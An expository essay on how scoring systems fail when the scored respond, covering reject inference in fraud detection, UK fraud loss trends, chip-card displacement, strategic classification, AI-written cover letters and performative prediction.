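Waiting does not reveal whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud detector for the online marketplace eBay, trained on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. These training-set sizes do not show what share of all payments eBay blocks. A detector trained only on the approved payments learns from a narrower and safer set than the payments it must classify in use.

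Qu and colleagues used the newest risk score of each blocked payment in place of the missing label. They tested the detector on payments from April to July 2026, at a setting that caught 80 percent of fraud by value. Of the money it stopped, 55 percent was fraudulent, compared with 47 percent for the existing system. But they warn that this method can pass on the older system's bias if that system blocked a payment for a reason the newer scores do not take into account.

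Testing has the same problem as training, because it also needs known outcomes. *SR-Fraud* (2026), for example, tests its detector on 16,140 payments that had all passed earlier checks. A detector's results on such payments are not direct evidence of how it would perform on the payments those checks stopped.

A bank could instead assume that everything it blocked was fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice and studies it in applications for bank accounts. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its model wrongly rejects 5 percent of the honest ones, or 495. If the bank labels every rejected applicant a fraudster and later adds the frauds it missed, its records list 595 fraudsters, 495 of whom are honest. The next model, trained on these records, learns to reject applicants who resemble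 those honest people.

Pombal and colleagues simulated four rounds in which a bank trains each model on the decisions of the last, using more than 500,000 real applications, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. In each round, they set the model to reject 5 percent of honest applicants according to the bank's own labels. By the end, the true rate was much higher, and among older applicants it had risen from about 8 percent to 30 percent. The researchers could see this because they had the true outcomes, but a bank with only its own labels would have gone on believing that the rate was 5 percent. Retraining was enough to induce this change without an opponent.

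Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a more general limit. Past labels alone cannot show a bank that the payments its system is approving today are not all fraudulent. The bank must also assume something about how fast fraud can change. Two worlds could match in every payment, score and label observed so far, while the payments being approved today are all genuine in one and all fraudulent in the other. Today's outcomes have not arrived, so the bank would have the same data in both worlds and make the same decision.

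Deng proposes that investigators check a random sample of the payments that the system would otherwise handle alone. The bank then adds an allowance for the age of this evidence:

current risk ≤ upper estimate from the checks + L × average age of the checks

where L is the fastest rate at which the bank assumes the risk can rise. Say the upper estimate is 0.6 percent and L is 0.02 percentage points a day. If the checks are ten days old on average, the bound is 0.8 percent, and if they are thirty days old, it is 1.2 percent. A bank that tolerates a risk of 1 percent could automate these approvals only with the fresher evidence. Deng has tried the method only with simulated checks, and it depends on L, which current scores cannot reveal. L is a domain assumption about fraudsters, who profit if the bank sets it too low.

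### When the customer makes the payment

British banks divide payment fraud into two categories. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into making it. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, gives the losses in each category before any reimbursement or recovery.

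| Losses (£ million) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |
| Total | 1,204.6 | 1,313.6 | 1,212.1 | 1,168.4 | 1,228.2 | 1,279.8 |

In 2025 unauthorised losses fell by 5 percent and authorised losses rose by 19 percent, which took the total to £1.28 billion. A natural explanation is that criminals moved from thefts that banks had learned to stop to ones they had not. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, said as much in UK Finance's announcement of the figures: banks were winning against traditional fraud, and criminals had shifted "from hacking systems to manipulating people".

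Whatever caused the rise, it exposes a gap in the original goal. The requirement R is that customers do not lose money to fraudsters. The specification S of a traditional detector is that it stops payments the customer did not make. To get from S to R, designers need the domain assumption K that fraudsters steal by making payments themselves. Authorised fraud made up 35 percent of losses in 2020 and 45 percent in 2025, and for these losses K is false. (It still holds for 94 percent of cases, because the typical unauthorised fraud is much smaller.)

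The labels have the same problem. Qu and colleagues labelled a payment fraudulent if it led to a chargeback (a forced refund) because the customer had not authorised it. A detector could score perfectly on these labels and still approve every payment that a fraudster had talked a customer into making. If investigators phone the customer to ask whether they made the payment, the customer will say yes. Retraining on more of these labels cannot correct the detector's goal, because the labels still count only unauthorised payments as fraud.

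UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work by chip and PIN. In April 2025 they came into their bank to pay another £15,000. Staff called the police, who found the roofers outside in a van and arrested them on suspicion of fraud. The card was real, the PIN was correct, and the customers wanted to pay. To stop such a payment, a bank has to judge whether the payee is honest, and it may have to overrule its customer.

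Some frauds fall between the two categories. Many online card purchases now require a one-time passcode, which the bank sends to the customer. Criminals persuade people to tell them the code, then use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. The passcodes made each theft smaller. The average loss from fraudulent remote purchases fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million, so criminals took nearly as much in total, £424 million in 2025 compared with £432 million in 2016.

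### How much of the rise is displacement?

The best British evidence for displacement comes from changes within authorised fraud. In some scams, customers mean to pay somebody legitimate, such as their solicitor, but a criminal gives them the wrong account details. Banks can catch many of these by checking whether the payee's name matches the account and showing a warning. Scams of this type made up over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

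In other scams, the money goes to the person the customer meant to pay, but the investment, romance or second-hand car is a sham. Losses from these scams rose by 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million. A name check finds nothing wrong, and customers who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Investment scams often begin with small, ordinary-looking payments, which make the larger ones that follow harder to detect.

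Displacement would produce this pattern, which resembles Hotmail's experience with two ways of hiding words in spam, but the rises are larger than the falls. UK Finance's percentages imply that losses from misdirected payments fell by about £21 million in 2025, while losses from sham deals rose by about £113 million. Total unauthorised losses fell by £41 million, and total authorised losses rose by £92 million. These totals can't show whether displacement accounts for the whole rise. It could if fraudsters earn more after they move, and they may well do so, since the average loss is about £2,300 in an authorised case and £184 in an unauthorised one.

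Criminals also kept attempting unauthorised fraud. Banks estimate that they prevented £1.68 billion of it in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024. Adding actual losses brings the total attempted to about £2.38 billion, up from £2.25 billion. The estimate of prevented fraud is less certain than the figure for losses, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a payment that a bank stopped. If the estimate is right, criminals were attempting more of both kinds of fraud.

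The longer record also counts against a simple account of displacement. Authorised losses had already peaked at £583.2 million in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell for two years before rising again. Unauthorised and authorised losses moved in opposite directions in only two of the five year-to-year changes since 2020. In the other three they rose or fell together, as they would if another factor were driving both.

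UK Finance puts much of the blame on online platforms, where 66 percent of authorised cases began in 2025. It wants technology companies to help pay for fraud prevention, so it has an interest in blaming them. Platforms do give fraudsters access to victims, but the online share of cases was higher in 2022, at 78 percent. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of cases with no known origin rose from 1 percent to 11 percent, so even the direction of the change in the online share is uncertain.

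Better tools for deception are another possible explanation for the rise. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which also sells fraud detection, write in the annual report that criminals use AI to make impersonation scams more convincing and to fake faces when opening accounts, but they give no count of the frauds that involved AI. Losses to scammers impersonating banks, the police and other organisations fell by 12 percent in 2025, although a cloned voice or a polished message would seem most useful in these scams. Banks' defences may have improved faster than the scams did, but the figures do not show that AI drove the rise.

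The reimbursement rules also changed in October 2024, and banks now have to repay most victims of authorised fraud for domestic transfers of up to £85,000. Victims who expect to get their money back have more reason to report the crime, which would increase recorded losses even if fraud stayed the same. Customers might also take less care, which would increase losses, but banks have a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments, which would reduce them. 2025 was the first full year under the rules, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes that year.

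### Chip cards in the United States

The chip card is the best-known example of fraud displacement in payments. A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a criminal can copy it onto a fake card. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, which makes copying almost useless. Online fraud rose sharply right after many countries introduced chips in the 2000s, because an online purchase requires only the card's details. People often assume that the same happened in the United States after October 2015, when card networks began making shops without chip terminals pay for certain frauds.

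Fumiko Hayashi tested this in two briefings on debit cards that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City published in 2025. She divided the value of fraud by the value of all payments of the same kind, which matters because online shopping was growing quickly. Online debit payments on networks such as Visa and Mastercard grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At a constant fraud rate of 0.15 percent, that growth would have raised annual losses from $540 million to $2.7 billion, even if fraudsters had not changed their methods.

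Hayashi separated the networks that traditionally relied on a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard, from those that relied on a PIN, such as STAR and NYCE. The rates below are in basis points, or cents lost per $100 spent.

| | Signature networks | PIN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud, 2013 to 2015 | 14.3 to 16.9 | 2.1 to 8.5 |
| Online fraud, 2015 to 2017 | Up by less than 2 | Up by less than 3 |
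| Online fraud, 2017 to 2019 | Up by slightly more than 2 | Down |
| Counterfeit fraud, 2015 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Counterfeit fraud, 2017 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Counterfeit fraud, 2021 | 9.1 | 1.7 |

On both types of network, online fraud rose more in the two years before the change than in the two years after it. By 2021, counterfeiting had fallen by almost half on the PIN networks but was back at its original level on the signature networks. After 2017, counterfeiting and the rate of online fraud both fell on the PIN networks and both rose on the signature networks. If fraudsters had been switching from counterfeit cards to online fraud, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions.

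Hayashi argues that fraudsters had little reason to move because magnetic-stripe fraud was still possible. American chip cards kept their stripes. A criminal could copy a stripe with a device hidden in a fuel pump, put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and rely on the terminal to read the stripe instead. Thieves could also use stolen cards fairly easily, because many purchases did not require a PIN. On the signature networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

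She adds in the Kansas City Fed's briefing on online payments that American companies already had fairly advanced online defences by 2015. Other countries had introduced chips a decade earlier, when online shopping was too small to justify such tools. Fraud therefore seems to move only when an old method has stopped working and a new one is poorly guarded. Neither condition held in the United States in 2015, so the behaviour of American fraudsters does not contradict the experience of other countries.

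The evidence covers only debit cards, at two-year intervals. The banks that supplied the fraud data did not report how their payments were split between shops and the internet, so Hayashi assumed that the split matched the industry's. Her figures end in 2021. A survey by the PULSE network found that the average online fraud rate rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, although it gave small card issuers as much weight as large ones. An increase four to eight years after the switch to chips would be hard to attribute to them, but it might mean that displacement can be slow.

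### Separating displacement from existing growth

Hayashi's comparison with 2013 shows the simplest way to check a claim of displacement. If online fraud was already growing before a new control arrived, only growth beyond the earlier trend could be due to the control. Britain's comparable figures for authorised fraud begin in 2020, and the pandemic distorts the first two years, leaving no steady trend to extend. Victims of investment and romance scams may also take years to realise what has happened, and UK Finance records the loss when a bank confirms it. To tell whether a rise came after a new control, researchers would need to know when each victim made the first payment.

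It would be easier to tell whether a control displaces fraud if banks introduced it at different times. If half of Britain's banks adopted a better check for stolen cards in January and the other half in July, displacement should make authorised losses rise after January among the first group's customers and after July among the second's. A simultaneous rise in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a new kind of fake advertisement. It could also mean that fraudsters driven away from the first group had started to deceive customers of the second, so comparing the groups might miss some displacement. Comparisons with other countries would help. UK Finance says that banks from Canada to Malaysia are worried about investment scams, and if such scams are growing as fast in countries whose banks have not tightened their controls, British controls are unlikely to be the main reason.

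Following the criminals' money would provide the most direct evidence. Fraudsters often move stolen money through the accounts of "money mules", people who let others use their bank accounts. If accounts that used to receive money from hacked bank accounts began to receive it from investment scams, that would be good evidence that the same groups had changed their methods. If the scam money went mainly to accounts with no connection to earlier fraud, new criminals would be the more likely explanation. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 money mules in 2025, so banks already hold some of the records needed for this comparison.

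## When the people being scored change their behaviour

Unlike spammers and fraudsters, most people whom institutions score do not need the system to fail. A good student and a good college both gain if the college admits the student, and a bank makes money from borrowers who repay. But if applicants, sellers and authors know what an institution looks at, many of them will change their behaviour to get a better decision. This is called strategic adaptation. It does not have to involve lying, but it can make the system less accurate.

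*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of books. Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might use the number of books as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with unread ones. The domain assumption that a house full of books produces a good student would then fail because the school relied on it.

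### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote of monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the later, better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version turns the tendency Goodhart described into a rule without exceptions. In practice a measure can lose some of its value and still be worth using.

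At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a law about what happens to the activity as well as the measure. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he argued, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, schools paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew, and the pupils also got worse lessons. Campbell did not blame the test, because he thought the same kind of test could be a good indicator where teachers aimed at general competence.

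The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic policy in 1976. Forecasters estimated from past data how households and firms behaved, then used the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. But households and firms had chosen that behaviour in response to the old policy, and they would choose differently under a new one. Suppose a government notices that unemployment was low in years of high inflation, and raises inflation permanently to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear, even though nobody has tried to corrupt a statistic. The Lucas critique implies that forecasters should model how people make decisions, since a summary of their past behaviour may not hold after the policy changes.

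### A school that expects parents to respond

Strategic classification applies that advice to scoring rules. Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which an institution first publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. Someone with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so someone whom the rule would reject acts like the sender in Dalvi's game, and makes the cheapest change that works if it costs less than 2. The institution foresees this and picks the rule that maximises

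P[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

where h(x) is the correct decision about the person's original features. In the terms of the satisfaction argument, K now contains a rule for how people will respond, as a defender of formal methods would want.

Suppose that children do well at a certain school if their parents own at least 100 books, and badly otherwise. A place is worth £100 to every family and a book costs £2, so parents will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, any family that starts with at least 51 books can reach it. The school can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 149. A family that starts with 100 books will then buy 49 more, but a family with 99 would have to buy 50, which would cost as much as the place is worth. The school again admits exactly the children who will do well, but many of their parents have had to buy books only to meet the cut-off.

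This correction works because every family pays the same price for a book. Now suppose that family C lives in a small flat, and finding room for a book brings the total cost of the book to £10.

| Family | Own books | Cost of each extra book | Cut-off of 100 | Cut-off of 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | £2 | Admitted, spends nothing | Admitted, spends £38 |
| B | 110 | £2 | Admitted, spends nothing | Admitted, spends £78 |
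| C | 110 | £10 | Admitted, spends nothing | Rejected, would have to spend £390 |
| D | 90 | £2 | Admitted, spends £20 | Rejected, would have to spend £118 |

With the lower cut-off, the school wrongly admits D's child, and with the higher one it wrongly rejects C's child, who has the same prospects as B's. The school can't judge all four correctly with any cut-off. C can afford to reach at most 119 books and D can afford to reach 139, so D can meet any cut-off that C can.

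Raising a threshold to offset gaming therefore hurts qualified people who find it hard to change. They may lack money, time or good advice, or think it wrong to buy books for show. Families A and B also lose, because they spend £116 between them on places they would otherwise have had for free. The institution in Hardt and colleagues' game has no reason to consider these losses, because its payoff counts only correct decisions. Whether it raises the threshold depends on how many applicants resemble C and how many resemble D.

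The institution also has to be able to find the best rule. When the cost of a change has a simple form, as it does for books at a fixed price, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For more general costs, they prove that even a good approximation is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them. Both results rest on standard conjectures in computer science. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had estimated its cost imperfectly. But reviewers who post spam are more like the senders in Dalvi's game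 than like parents or borrowers, so the test is weak evidence about how ordinary applicants behave.

An institution could instead keep its rule secret, as credit-scoring companies often do. But Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak. Outsiders can also often infer a rule from the decisions, as spammers did with Hotmail's filter. Applicants have a better claim than spammers to know how an institution will judge them, and regulations sometimes require the institution to tell them.

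### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the person's original features. That makes sense when the change improves only the score. Unread books do nothing for a child, and a borrower who merely rewords the application form is no more likely to repay. It makes less sense for a borrower who pays off a debt to raise a credit score, because the borrower may now be a better risk. If the bank raises its threshold to offset the higher scores, it discourages borrowers from doing something that would benefit both them and the bank.

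To tell improvement from gaming, the bank needs to know what causes people to repay. Suppose its records show that 5 percent of borrowers with small debts default, compared with 15 percent of those with large debts. The payments on large debts may use up people's income and cause the defaults, in which case a borrower who clears a large debt becomes safer. Or unsteady work may cause both the debts and the defaults, in which case a borrower who clears the debt with a gift from a relative is as likely to default as before. A rule that rewards small debts would encourage improvement in the first case and gaming in the second, but the bank's records could be identical in both.

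The bank could settle the matter by helping a random selection of borrowers pay off their debts, then checking whether they defaulted less often than the others. More records of the same kind would not settle it. In "Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise", John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved the general point that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a causal problem.

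Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how scoring rules affect what people put effort into. Suppose a student can raise a homework mark by studying or by copying, but can raise a test mark only by studying. If copying is easier, a teacher who gives homework a lot of weight will get copied homework, and giving the test more weight may make studying the better use of the student's time. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that if some reasonable rule can encourage the effort the teacher wants, a weighted sum of the marks can too. To choose the weights, the teacher has to know how much each kind of effort raises each mark, which a table of past marks does not show.

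### Cover letters as a costly signal

Some strategic behaviour is useful even though it improves nobody. Writing a careful cover letter does not make someone a better programmer. But if good programmers find such letters easier to write than bad programmers do, or have more reason to take the trouble, an employer can learn something from the letter. The economist Michael Spence called this signalling in 1973. In the school example, how easily a family could add a book depended on storage space, which had nothing to do with the child. Had it been easy only for families who read the books, buying them would have been an informative signal. A signal loses its value when it becomes easier for everyone to produce, and language models have had this effect on writing.

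*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares job applications on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employers on the site post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. In April 2023 the site added its own tool, which wrote the letter at the click of a button for workers on certain paid plans. Employers could not see who had used it. ChatGPT was external drift, but the site itself induced a change in the evidence employers relied on when it added the tool.

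The researchers used a language model to score each letter on nine criteria, giving double weight to the five about how well it fitted the job. A letter copied almost unchanged from another of the worker's applications scored zero on those five. To estimate effort, they recorded the time from when a worker first opened the job post to when they applied, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. In the comparison below, the later figures are for jobs posted after 26 March 2024, and a standard deviation measures how much letters typically differ.

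| | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a letter, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

By the second measure, letters lost about 40 percent of their value to employers. The scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the effect of a single point on hiring fell by almost two-thirds. Letters still differed from one another, but the differences had become less informative.

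The records of time spent suggest why. Before ChatGPT, a worker's letters fit the job better when that worker spent longer on the application. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. Workers who took longer were still more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but employers cannot see how long a worker took, and they could no longer infer it from the letter.

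This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over the same period. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so employers may have read each letter less carefully. Galdin and Silbert partly allow for this by concentrating on applications that employers had probably looked at. The timing also supports their explanation. The effect of letters on hiring began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the site launched its tool. Average scores jumped in the month the tool launched, even when the researchers compared each worker's letters only with other letters by the same worker.

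### Who gets the job

Galdin and Silbert used a model to estimate whether employers ended up hiring less able people, because the records do not show this directly. They built the model from data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, and the number of jobs filled fell by only 1.5 percent.

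Employers did worse at picking able workers partly because they relied more on price once the letters were useless. In the model, abler workers tend to need slightly higher pay to take a job, so less able workers undercut them. If able workers had been the cheapest, employers could have found many of them by price alone.

The 19 percent figure is therefore a prediction about an extreme case in which employers give letters no weight. In the real market, employers still gave them some weight in 2024. The researchers also did not test workers' ability directly. They inferred it from the prices workers asked and the time they spent applying, on the assumption that more able workers find this effort easier. In the actual data, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, but twice as many applicants competing for each job could have produced the same result.

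In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) tracked hiring on the same site for eight months around the launch of its writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and PHP programming. They measured fit by the words a cover letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the link between fit and the chance that an employer would contact the worker weakened by 52 percent. For letters written without the site's tool, it weakened by 36 percent. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, but anyone who wrote unaided faced the same doubts from employers.

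Cui and colleagues found no visible change in wages or in the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. They call this result preliminary, since it covers only the first months. It does not contradict the simulation's main prediction, because employers can fill as many jobs as before and still choose different people.

As a partial substitute for the letter, employers relied more on a worker's reputation score on the site, and the link between that score and the chance of contact grew by 22 percent. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other visible characteristics account for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Reputation also doesn't help newcomers, who are like honest senders of email with no history. In the period after ChatGPT, 84 percent of the workers who applied for the coding jobs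 had never won a job on the site.

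## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change its own outcome even when nobody is trying to influence it. Job applicants rewrite their letters to get a better decision, but the members who followed the gym's app only wanted a free machine. Similarly, a bank whose model predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, and the higher payments then make the default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and set out a mathematical theory of them. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a performative utterance such as "I apologise" performs an action instead of describing one.

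### The data a model produces

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the cases it will be used on. Each case z has features and an outcome, such as a borrower's income and whether the borrower repaid. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model with parameters θ is about case z, and training finds the θ with the lowest average loss on past cases.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed collection of cases with D(θ), the distribution of cases that occurs while model θ is in use. It plays the part of K(S) in the satisfaction argument, with a probability distribution in place of a list of statements. The loss that the model's owner will actually experience is the performative risk,

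PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, so "the best model" can mean two things. A model θₛ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data produced by its own deployment:

θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₛ).

The owner can retrain a stable model on the new data and will get the same model back. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after the world had responded to it:

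θₒ = the θ that minimises PR(θ).

To check that a model is stable, the owner needs only the data from its own time in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to check, because the owner has to compare the model with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would have produced. (The school that raised its cut-off to 149 books was looking for an optimal rule. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.)

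### Retraining a forecast

Suppose a village museum forecasts its daily visits. The manager schedules more guides when the forecast is higher, and more guides attract more people, so a forecast of θ produces an average of 10 + 0.5θ visits a day. At the end of each month, the museum replaces its forecast with that month's average, which minimizes the squared error on the month's data.

The museum begins with a forecast of 0 and gets 10 visits a day. It then forecasts 10 and gets 15, then forecasts 15 and gets 17.5. The gap between the forecast and 20 halves every month, and the forecast settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If visitors responded more strongly, so that the average was 10 + 1.2θ, the forecasts would be 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they would keep growing until the village had no more visitors to supply and the formula no longer held.

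Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle down. From any starting point, it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance. If two distributions were heaps of sand, this would be the average distance the sand would have to move to turn one heap into the other. In the museum example, raising the forecast by 1 shifts the whole distribution up by 0.5 visits, so ε is 0.5.

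The other two constants describe the loss. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the model moves away from its best value, so a large γ means that the best model moves less when the data change. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change, so a large β allows a small change in the data to move the best model further. For squared error, (y − θ)², the slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 when either θ or y changes by 1, so γ and β are both 2 and the threshold is 1. The museum with a response of 0.5 is below the threshold, and the one with 1.2 is above it.

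The proof follows the effect of one round of retraining. If two models are one unit apart, their data are at most ε apart, and the models that the owner would train on those data are at most εβ/γ apart. When εβ/γ is less than 1, every round brings the models closer together, and they converge on the stable one. The direction of the response doesn't matter. If forecasts of a crowd kept people away, so that the average was 30 − 0.5θ, successive forecasts would be 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and would also settle at 20.

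The further the product is below 1, the faster the forecast settles. With a response of 0.5, the museum's forecast comes within 0.1 of its final value after eight rounds. With a response of 0.95, it would eventually settle at 200, but it would take 149 rounds to get as close, or more than twelve years of monthly retraining. The museum's other circumstances would probably change in that time.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the conditions on ε, γ and β is dropped, retraining may never converge. A stable model may not even exist if people respond abruptly. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives at least a 50 percent chance of a traffic jam, and crowd onto it otherwise. After a day with a jam, the retrained app predicts a jam, so the road stays clear. After the clear day, it predicts a clear road, and the jam returns. A forecast of exactly 50 percent has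 the lowest squared error, although the road would then be clear every day.

Exceeding the threshold does not guarantee failure, because ε describes the strongest response anywhere in the range of possible models. For example, a museum's visitors might respond strongly only to forecasts above 500, and its forecasts may never go that high.

### Learning about the world and steering it

Now suppose that coach parties sometimes turn up unannounced, and that they do so more often when the museum has many guides. The variance of daily visits, a measure of how much they differ from day to day, becomes σ² + 2θ. Retraining still leads to a forecast of 20, because the average number of visits has not changed. But the expected squared error of a forecast is the variance plus the square of its average miss,

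σ² + 2θ + (10 − 0.5θ)²,

and this is lowest when θ is 16.

| Forecast in use | Average visits | Variance | Average miss, squared | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (stable) | 20 | σ² + 40 | 0 | σ² + 40 |
| 16 (optimal) | 18 | σ² + 32 | 4 | σ² + 36 |

The optimal forecast is two visits too low on average, but its error is smaller than the stable forecast's because acting on it makes visits easier to predict. The improvement does not come from better information about visitors. If the museum had scheduled its guides for 20 visits and somebody had privately guessed 16, the guess would have had an error of σ² + 56, which is 16 worse than the stable forecast. The error falls by 20, to σ² + 36, only when the manager acts on the forecast of 16 and schedules fewer guides.

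The change of 16 measures learning, which is how well a model fits the world as it is, while the change of 20 measures steering, which is how far the model moves the world towards conditions it predicts better. A program that minimises performative risk treats the two alike. The museum wanted a forecast so that it could look after its visitors, but this program would lower its error by discouraging some of them from coming.

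Steering can also exaggerate differences between people. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin that also works for lending. Suppose a bank lends to equal numbers of salaried and casual workers. If it predicted a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone, 70 percent of the salaried workers and 30 percent of the casual workers would repay. But the bank uses its predictions to set interest rates, and for every 10 points a prediction moves away from 50, the actual repayment rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

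| | Predicted repayment, salaried and casual | Actual repayment, salaried and casual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true, partly because the bank acts on them. The optimal model overestimates casual workers' risk of default, so the bank charges them higher interest rates, which push a few more of them into default. Defaults are easier to predict when the default rate is closer to 0 or 100 percent, so the bank's accuracy improves.

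When people respond only weakly, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. When people respond more strongly, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They also give conditions under which an owner can minimise performative risk directly. Whether the owner should do so depends on where the improvement would come from. A school may welcome a scoring rule that encourages studying, but a museum would not want a forecast that keeps visitors away.

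### What convergence does not promise

A stable model fits the data it produces, but it can still have bad results for everyone involved. In the lending example, casual workers repay less often under the stable model than they would if the bank charged everyone the same rate. The retraining theorem does not account for this harm to borrowers, because ℓ measures only predictive accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, whatever the owner deployed in between. Gym members who give up on the app after a second bad week break this assumption, and so do spammers who remember what worked last year. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later work that drops the assumption, but the simple condition ε < γ/β relies on it.

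The theorem also does not supply the value of ε. The owner can calculate γ and β from the chosen loss, but ε depends on people's behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with real credit records, but they chose how strongly borrowers responded and assumed that the response did not affect repayment. The simulation can illustrate the theorem, but it is not evidence of how strongly real borrowers respond.

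With a limited number of cases, chance differences add noise to every round. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee then requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the original threshold, and ensures only that the model will end up near the stable one. The owner also has to decide how often to deploy updates. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that deploying too eagerly may shift the data so much that the model fails to converge, while never deploying gives up the chance of reaching a stable model.

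Many current models are neural networks, whose loss usually lacks the simple bowl shape that a positive γ requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this difficulty by treating the data as dependent on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because a borrower responds to the interest rate, regardless of which parameters produced it.

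### Medical warnings that prompt treatment

Some predictions are useful because people can act on them to prevent the predicted outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. If the help works, many of these pupils graduate, and the model appears to have been wrong about them. Doctors use predictions in the same way when they give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack.

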